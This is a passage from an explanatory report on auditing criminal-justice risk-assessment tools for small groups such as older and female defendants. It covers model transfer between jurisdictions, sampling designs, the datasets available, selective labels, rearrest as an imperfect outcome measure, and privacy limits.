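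A rival approach gives each age group its own table of risks. *age tables improve sex offender risk* (2010) describes tables that Wollert and colleagues built from data on 5,880 men in New Zealand and 3,425 others. Helmus and colleagues object that separate tables leave few men over 60 in each cell, and that the method relies on a doubtful assumption about how scores relate to reoffending in different samples. *The MATS-1 Risk Assessment Scale*, which tested the tables on 3,510 men, raises concerns about lost precision and unsuitable statistics.

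One deduction may also not fit everyone over 60. *Are Civilly Detained and Committed Sexually Violent Persons Released After Age 60* points out that older men whom a state considers for indefinite detention may be riskier than older men in ordinary samples. Research presented by Safer Society (2025) compares 939 New York men released after 60 by whether they had offended before or after that age. Men who first offend in old age could be an exception to the usual fall in risk with age, for example because of cognitive decline or easier access to grandchildren. Helmus (2024) examines the same question for higher-risk men and for men with paedophilia, using data on 14,918 men from 27 samples and 9,984 from New York.

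### Moving a model from one place to another

Wang and colleagues trained nine kinds of model on 1,954 people from Broward County and on about 250,000 people from Kentucky, then tested each model in both places. The table gives the AUC of an additive model for predicting any reoffending within two years.

| Trained in | Tested in Broward County | Tested in Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Broward County | 0.66 | 0.70 |
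| Kentucky | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The local model performs better in both columns. The Kentucky data covered more than a hundred times as many people, yet the model trained on it ranked Broward defendants less accurately than a model trained on fewer than 2,000 people from Broward. All nine kinds of model lost accuracy when transferred in either direction.

Some of the loss may come from differences in how reoffending was recorded. In Kentucky, a person counted as a reoffender only if a new charge led to a conviction, while in Broward any new charge was enough. The recorded rates were 20% in Kentucky and 45% in Broward. A Kentucky model would therefore badly underestimate the recorded risk in Broward, an error that the AUC does not measure.

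The places also differed in how they related risk to age. Wang and colleagues produced a simple points rule for each. In Broward, a person gets a point for being 31 or younger, one for four or more earlier misdemeanour charges, and one for a charge in the past three years. Kentucky's rule counts only prior arrests. For someone with no earlier charges or arrests, the rules give these risks:

| Age | Broward rule | Kentucky rule |
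|---|---|---|
| 22 | 27% | 12% |
| 75 | 12% | 12% |

An auditor who borrowed the Kentucky rule would lose the distinction between young and old. The study doesn't report whether moving a model reduces accuracy more for women or older people than for others.

Differences between places also limit how much a large outside dataset can help. Suppose the rate for over-70s typically differs by 10 points from one place to another. With a rate of 20%, the earlier formula gives the outside pattern the same weight as 0.16/0.01 = 16 local people. The weight can't exceed that even if the outside file contains a million over-70s, because more records from elsewhere don't show how this county differs. Combining the pattern with the 35 local people would give an estimate of 14%.

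A tool's ranking of people by risk seems to carry over to new places better than its predicted risk levels. *Testing the Static-99R as a Global Screen* (Sandbukt, Skardhamar and colleagues, 2020) followed 858 people released from Norwegian prisons and found accuracy similar to that in earlier studies, although only 29 committed a new sexual offence. In Sweden, *A Static-99R Validation Study on Individuals With Mental Disorders* reports an AUC of 0.79 among 100 people followed for five years, but the tool predicted 43% more reoffenders than there were. A sensible compromise is to borrow the ranking and use local records to set the overall risk level, which requires data on far fewer people than building a new model.

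### When to decline to give a number

Sometimes there is nothing suitable to borrow. After combining 24 samples, Helmus and colleagues had only eight men aged 60 or over whom Static-99R rated high risk, and they declined to comment on how often such men reoffend. If one of the eight had reoffended, the 95% interval for the reoffending rate would run from 2% to 47%. They also left women out of the data, so Static-99R's age points are not evidence about older women. Wang and colleagues reported no results by race or sex for Broward because the groups were too small.

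An auditor can decide whether to give a figure by trying several defensible assumptions. For the over-70s, the estimates above run from 11% to 20%, and their own records are consistent with anything from 4.5% to 26%. If the court's cutoff for high risk is 30%, the auditor can say that the group's average risk is probably below it under any of these assumptions. If the cutoff is 15%, the answer depends on the assumption, so the auditor should report the range without assigning the group a risk category.

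Disagreement between models is a poor signal for this purpose, because models trained on resampled data can all predict "no" for a 75-year-old even though the data include few people that age. A rule for scarce groups also has to account for the number of similar people in the data.

Withholding a figure does little harm to an audit, but when a risk tool withholds one, the judge must still make a decision. Wang and colleagues cite research in which statistical models predicted reoffending better than human judgement did. This is a reason to give the judge a wide range where the records support one, along with the number of people it is based on. It is a weaker reason to give a precise score for a group in which nobody has checked the model. A court that leaves the score blank should say that it lacks data, so that nobody reads the blank as a sign of danger.

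## What would it take to sample enough people?

Estimating rates for the over-70s without using data from other groups or places requires a larger sample of people over 70. With 1,000 of them instead of 35, the 95% interval for their reoffending rate would narrow from 4.5–26% to 9–13%. An auditor could then detect a gap of 4 to 5 percentage points in false positive rates.

The table shows how many randomly drawn records would yield 1,000 people from each group, at the shares in the Broward file.

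| Group | Share of records | Random records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 19% | 5,300 |
| Aged 18 to 20 | 3% | 33,000 |
| Over 70 | 0.5% | 200,000 |
| Women over 70 | about 0.1% | about 1 million |

### Sampling by age and sex

An auditor who can sample by age needs only 1,000 records to study 1,000 people over 70. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides a list of defendants into groups, called strata, and draws a chosen number at random from each. The sheriff's list included dates of birth, which ProPublica used for matching, so an auditor with such a list could select the oldest defendants before searching for their later arrests.

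This saves work, but the list must still contain 1,000 people over 70. Broward County scored about 59 people in that age group before trial in two years. At that rate it would take 34 years to reach 1,000, or one year in 34 counties of the same size.

Each additional group needs its own sample. For audits that compare how often a model labels each group positive, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) gives a formula in which the total sample size grows in proportion to the number of groups.

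A stratified sample has the wrong mix of people, so the auditor needs weights to describe the whole population:

weight = people in the stratum on the list / people sampled from the stratum.

Suppose a list of 200,000 defendants includes 1,000 over 70, and the auditor samples all of them plus 4,000 of the others. Each older person gets a weight of 1 and each younger person a weight of about 50. If 11% of the over-70s and 45% of the others reoffended, the sample's unweighted reoffending rate would be 38%, while the weighted rate would match the full list's rate of 44.8%.

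The auditor also needs the weights to estimate rates for groups that cut across the strata, such as women. If 19% of each stratum were women, a fifth of the women in this sample would be over 70, compared with one in 200 women on the list. Without weights, the auditor would underestimate women's reoffending rate.

### Choosing the next records as results come in

In adaptive sampling, the auditor uses the results so far to decide whom to sample next. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, propose repeating three steps:

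- Measure the model's error for each group on a fixed comparison set.
- Draw a new record from the group with the highest error.
- Adjust the model slightly to fit that record.

For models such as logistic regression, this method provably approaches the lowest achievable error for the worst-off group, apart from an extra error that depends on the smallest group's comparison set. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) pursues the same goal with a fixed number of records.

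This rule would probably fail for the over-70s. Even a model that always predicts "no" is wrong about them less often than models are about everyone else, so the rule would keep sampling younger people. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a group whose outcomes are inherently hard to predict can take up all the sampling. They suggest mixing in records from the general population.

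Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, object that sampling from the worst group ignores how much each new record helps and what it costs. In their hypothetical example, a researcher has a budget of 1,000 to label satellite images from four countries. Images from one country cost twice as much, and images from another help that country only half as much. Always sampling the worst-off country gives all four a performance score of 18.8. The plan with the highest average score raises it to 21.4, but those two countries score only 17.3.

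Under their formula, that plan includes no images from those two countries. An auditor who maximised average accuracy could likewise end up collecting no data on defendants over 70. Cai and colleagues let the researcher give chosen groups more weight, which makes the researcher's priorities explicit.

An auditor can instead draw the next records from the group with the least certain estimate. In the Broward file, the standard error is 5.4 points for the 35 people over 70 and would be about 3.5 points for 200 people aged 18 to 20, assuming half of the younger group reoffend. The auditor would add people over 70 until there were about 80, and then divide new records between the two groups. The auditor should measure uncertainty with Wilson's interval, because the standard error is zero if nobody sampled from a group has been rearrested, and sampling from that group could then stop after only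 a few people.

Adaptive sampling works best when results arrive quickly. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) audits language models by starting with a stratified set of queries and choosing later ones based on the answers. An auditor following new defendants would wait two years for each round of results. The method is more practical with an archive, where the outcomes already exist and the work is in tracing them.

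### Dividing people between training and testing

An auditor who fits an outcome model has to divide the available people between training and testing. The table shows three ways to divide 1,000 people over 70. It assumes that 11% reoffend, that the false positive rate is near 30%, and that the auditor already knows the rate for younger people precisely.

| Training | Testing | Standard error of the group's average risk in training | Smallest detectable gap in false positive rates |
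|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 1.1 points | 9.6 points |
| 500 | 500 | 1.4 points | 6.1 points |
| 200 | 800 | 2.2 points | 4.8 points |

The common 80/20 split between training and test data leaves too few records to test a scarce group well. An even split does little harm to training here, although a model with many features specific to older people would need more training records. The auditor can choose a different split for each group, since 20% of a very large group is plenty for testing.

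In cross-validation, the auditor repeatedly refits the model and tests it on the people left out, so everyone is used for both fitting and testing. This tests the method of building the model rather than one finished version. With adaptive sampling, the final test also needs people who played no part in choosing the records, because the sampling procedure uses its comparison set repeatedly.

### What the Wisconsin file contains

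Ash, Goel and colleagues (2023) released *WCLD*, a dataset of 1,476,967 criminal cases from Wisconsin's 72 county courts, covering 2000 to 2018. They paid the state $12,500 for a year's access to the underlying records. Men account for 80.4% of the cases, which leaves about 289,000 for women. About 759,000 cases involve people under 30, and 701,000 involve people aged 30 to 60. The remaining 1.2%, or about 17,400 cases, should involve people over 60. The published summary doesn't separate people over 70, but the dataset gives each person's age at judgment.

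Even this file has few cases for some groups. It includes 13,540 cases with Asian defendants, but only about 74 involve people over 60. If women make up the same share of defendants at every age, about nine of those 74 cases involve women.

Each row is a case rather than a person, so the reoffending rate of 42% may differ from the share of people who reoffended. Suppose one person has a single case and another has four, each within two years of the last. Three of the five cases are followed by another, a rate of 60%, but only one of the two people reoffended. The same person can also appear in both the training and test data. Ash and colleagues provide a split that prevents this.

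The file contains no risk-tool scores, so an auditor can't use it to check whether COMPAS overestimates anyone's risk. It can show how reoffending varies with age and sex among people with similar records. Even for that purpose, it has flaws that matter more for some groups:

- Ash and colleagues link a person's cases by name and date of birth, and warn that the link fails when someone changes their name. Women who take a husband's surname could therefore appear to have shorter records than they do.
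- The court records begin in 1970 and are incomplete in the early years. Someone who was 75 in 2000 was already 45 when they begin, so the file may miss much of that person's record and overstate their age at first offence.
- It covers only convictions in Wisconsin, and there are no jail records to show how long people were in custody.

### Newer files with scores

Virginia's data come closer to what an audit of a risk tool needs. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Virginia Pretrial Data Project* (2025) combines eight data systems to follow adults charged with a crime in 2023. Of 300,961 people, it analyses the 72,439 who faced a new charge punishable by jail and for whom a judge or magistrate decided on bail. The Commission calculated a PSA score for each person and recorded missed court dates and new arrests. State law requires the Commission to publish the data without names.

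The table adds the 2021 and 2022 groups. Someone arrested in more than one year can appear more than once.

| | Broward County | Wisconsin | Virginia, 2021 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 7,214 people | 1,476,967 cases | 215,519 entries |
| Women | 1,395 | about 289,000 | 57,903 |
| Youngest group | about 200 (18 to 20) | about 759,000 (under 30) | 44,703 (18 to 25) |
| Oldest group | about 35 (over 70) | about 17,400 (over 60) | 4,602 (over 65) |
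| Risk scores | COMPAS | None | PSA, calculated afterwards |

Courts released about 4,300 Virginia defendants over 65 before trial. If 10% of them had a new arrest, an auditor could detect an error as small as 1.3 percentage points in the arrest rate implied by their PSA scores. The PSA study by Silver and colleagues included defendants only up to age 68, so these records could extend the evidence to older defendants.

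But the scores leave out convictions in other states, and about 30% of the 2022 group had an out-of-state record. An error in a group's scores could therefore come from the Commission's data rather than the PSA. The Commission urges caution about very small groups.

Other large datasets may help with particular questions. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) uses more than 5 million Maryland cases from 2012 to 2020, with defendants' age, sex and race. The New York Office of Court Administration's *Pretrial Release Data* covers arraignments from 2020 to 2023, including release decisions and rearrests. *From Docket Minutes to Case Trajectories* (2026) turns New Orleans court clerks' notes into structured case histories, and others could adapt its method where courts don't publish better data.

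A large file can also lack outcomes. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission publishes supplementary files of every arrest or charge from 2018 to 2022, including repeat contacts with the same person. The files don't record whether defendants were later arrested or missed court dates. Researchers can use them to count the older women who enter the system, but not to measure how often those women reoffend.

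### What happens when the training data change

Li, Goel and Ash (2022), in *Data-Centric Factors in Algorithmic Fairness*, used the Wisconsin records to test whether training on more data makes predictions fairer. They trained logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on samples of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 cases. They repeated this 300 times and tested the models on a separate 20% of the records.

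Logistic regression hardly changed in accuracy or in its error gaps between Black and white defendants. XGBoost changed a little, usually by less than 1 percentage point, and the gaps did not always shrink.

Li and colleagues also changed the mix of the training data in five ways. One version had equal numbers of Black and white defendants, another had equal reoffending rates, and a third had both. The third produced the largest gaps in error rates, so balancing the training data does not guarantee equal error rates. They call this result surprising and leave the explanation to later work.

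These experiments leave open whether more records would help with scarce groups. The smallest training sample would have had about 225 cases of Black defendants but only about 12 of people over 60. The models also used only sex, age, type of offence and prior record, so they had few patterns to learn. Repeating the experiment by age would be a better test, and the Wisconsin file has enough cases of people over 60 to do it.

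### People whom courts don't release

A larger dataset can still lack outcomes for the same kinds of defendants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this as the problem of selective labels, in which earlier decisions determine whose outcomes anyone can observe. If a judge keeps a person in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have missed court or committed a new offence.

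In an invented example, courts release 90% of older defendants, and police rearrest 11% of those released.

| | Small file | Large file |
|---|---|---|
| Older defendants | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Released | 900 | 90,000 |
| Rearrested | 99 | 9,900 |
| 95% interval for the released | 9% to 13% | 10.8% to 11.2% |
| Possible rate if courts released everyone | 9.9% to 19.9% | 9.9% to 19.9% |

The range in the last row runs from the case where none of the detained people would have been rearrested to the case where all of them would. More records narrow the interval for released people but do not narrow this range, because its width always equals the share of people whom courts detain.

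By that measure, the problem is smaller for women and older people than for men. In Virginia in 2023, courts detained 6.7% of women, 6.8% of people over 65 and 15% of men. The problem is much worse at high scores, since courts detained 37% of people with the highest PSA score for new arrests and 7% of those with the lowest. Positive predictive value includes only people with high scores, so it has the largest gap in its evidence.

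Researchers can narrow the range by making assumptions. *Triage Score* (2026) ran a randomised trial of the PSA in Utah and obtained all the documents that judges saw when making their first release decision. If nothing else influenced the judges, released people with similar documents can stand in for those in custody.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses differences between New York City judges. If judges receive similar cases and one releases 97% of defendants, that judge's records leave a range only 3 points wide. But both methods need many comparable people, and a single judge may see only a few defendants over 70 in a year.

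### Rearrest is not reoffending

An arrest record misses offences that police never discover and includes some people who did nothing. If *p* is the share of a group who commit a new offence, *c* is the chance that police arrest someone who did, and *w* is the chance that they arrest someone who did not, then

recorded rate = *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*w*.

Suppose 40% of both younger and older defendants commit a new offence, and police never arrest the wrong person. If police arrest 75% of the younger offenders and 50% of the older ones, the recorded rates are 30% and 20%. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of this 10-point gap, even though both groups offend at the same rate. The chance of arrest may well vary by age and sex, but we can't tell by how much from court files, because they don't include offences that led to no arrest.

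Some statistical models are designed to correct for recording errors. In a worked example using Virginia's pretrial tool, *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) treats recorded pretrial failure as an imperfect sign of actual failure. After the correction, the average estimated risk of failure was 19% for released people with a recorded failure and 13% for those without one. Such estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how the errors arise.

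Definitions of rearrest also vary between files. The Utah study counted citations as well as arrests, while Virginia counts only in-state arrests, and only until the case ends or 15 months of follow-up have passed. Even within New York City, CJA's *Key Data Sources* lists three public measures of rearrest, which cover the days a person was on release in a given month, the whole time before the case ends, and a full year after arrest. An auditor who pooled older defendants from all these places would average different outcomes.

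### Old records and missing features

The scarcer the group, the further back an auditor has to go to find enough people, and the more the law and policing may have changed in the meantime. For example, Virginia ended its presumption against bail for certain defendants in July 2021. Its rate of new arrests among released defendants fell from 23.5% for the 2020 cohort to 18.6% for the 2023 cohort.

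Li and colleagues trained models on successive two-year periods of Wisconsin data and tested them on later years. The gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants fell from about 8 points in the earliest period to under 2 in the latest, while the AUC barely changed. Better record-keeping may explain part of the shift, because the average number of recorded prior offences was about four times as high in 2018 as in 2000. An auditor who checked only the AUC would not notice that the older data were a poor guide.

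Sampling more people also doesn't add information about each person. XGBoost, trained on roughly a million cases, reached an AUC of 0.70 in Wisconsin, about the same as COMPAS in Broward County. The places and outcomes differ, so these figures don't show which model is better. But the Wisconsin file has no questionnaire answers about work or drug use, and Tan and colleagues' test had already pointed to missing features as a limit on the Broward data.

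### Privacy rules

Rare combinations of features make people easy to identify. The Wisconsin file has about 74 cases of Asian defendants over 60, or about one per county, so a neighbour could recognise the person from age, race and county alone. Ash and colleagues therefore removed names, dates of birth and dates of court events, and replaced counties with codes, although researchers can ask for the key. New York gives only the month and year of each event. Virginia's first file, which covers October 2017, leaves out defendants' full criminal records, according to Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Virginia Pre-Trial Data Project*.

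Published tables can leave out information that files of individual records include. If an agency withheld every count below 10, a common kind of rule, it could report that a county had 35 defendants over 70 but not that four of them reoffended. Readers could still calculate a reoffending rate for young men, but not for the older defendants, the group that most needed checking.

Some people are missing from the source data. Virginia's project excludes defendants under 18, and Wisconsin's public records omit sealed and confidential cases. If courts seal young people's records more often than other people's, the public records will understate how often young people reoffend.

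Removing names also prevents an outsider from adding a tool's scores to a file that lacks them. An agency that holds both the scores and the court records could link them itself. It could then either publish error rates with intervals for each group or let approved researchers calculate them on its own computers.
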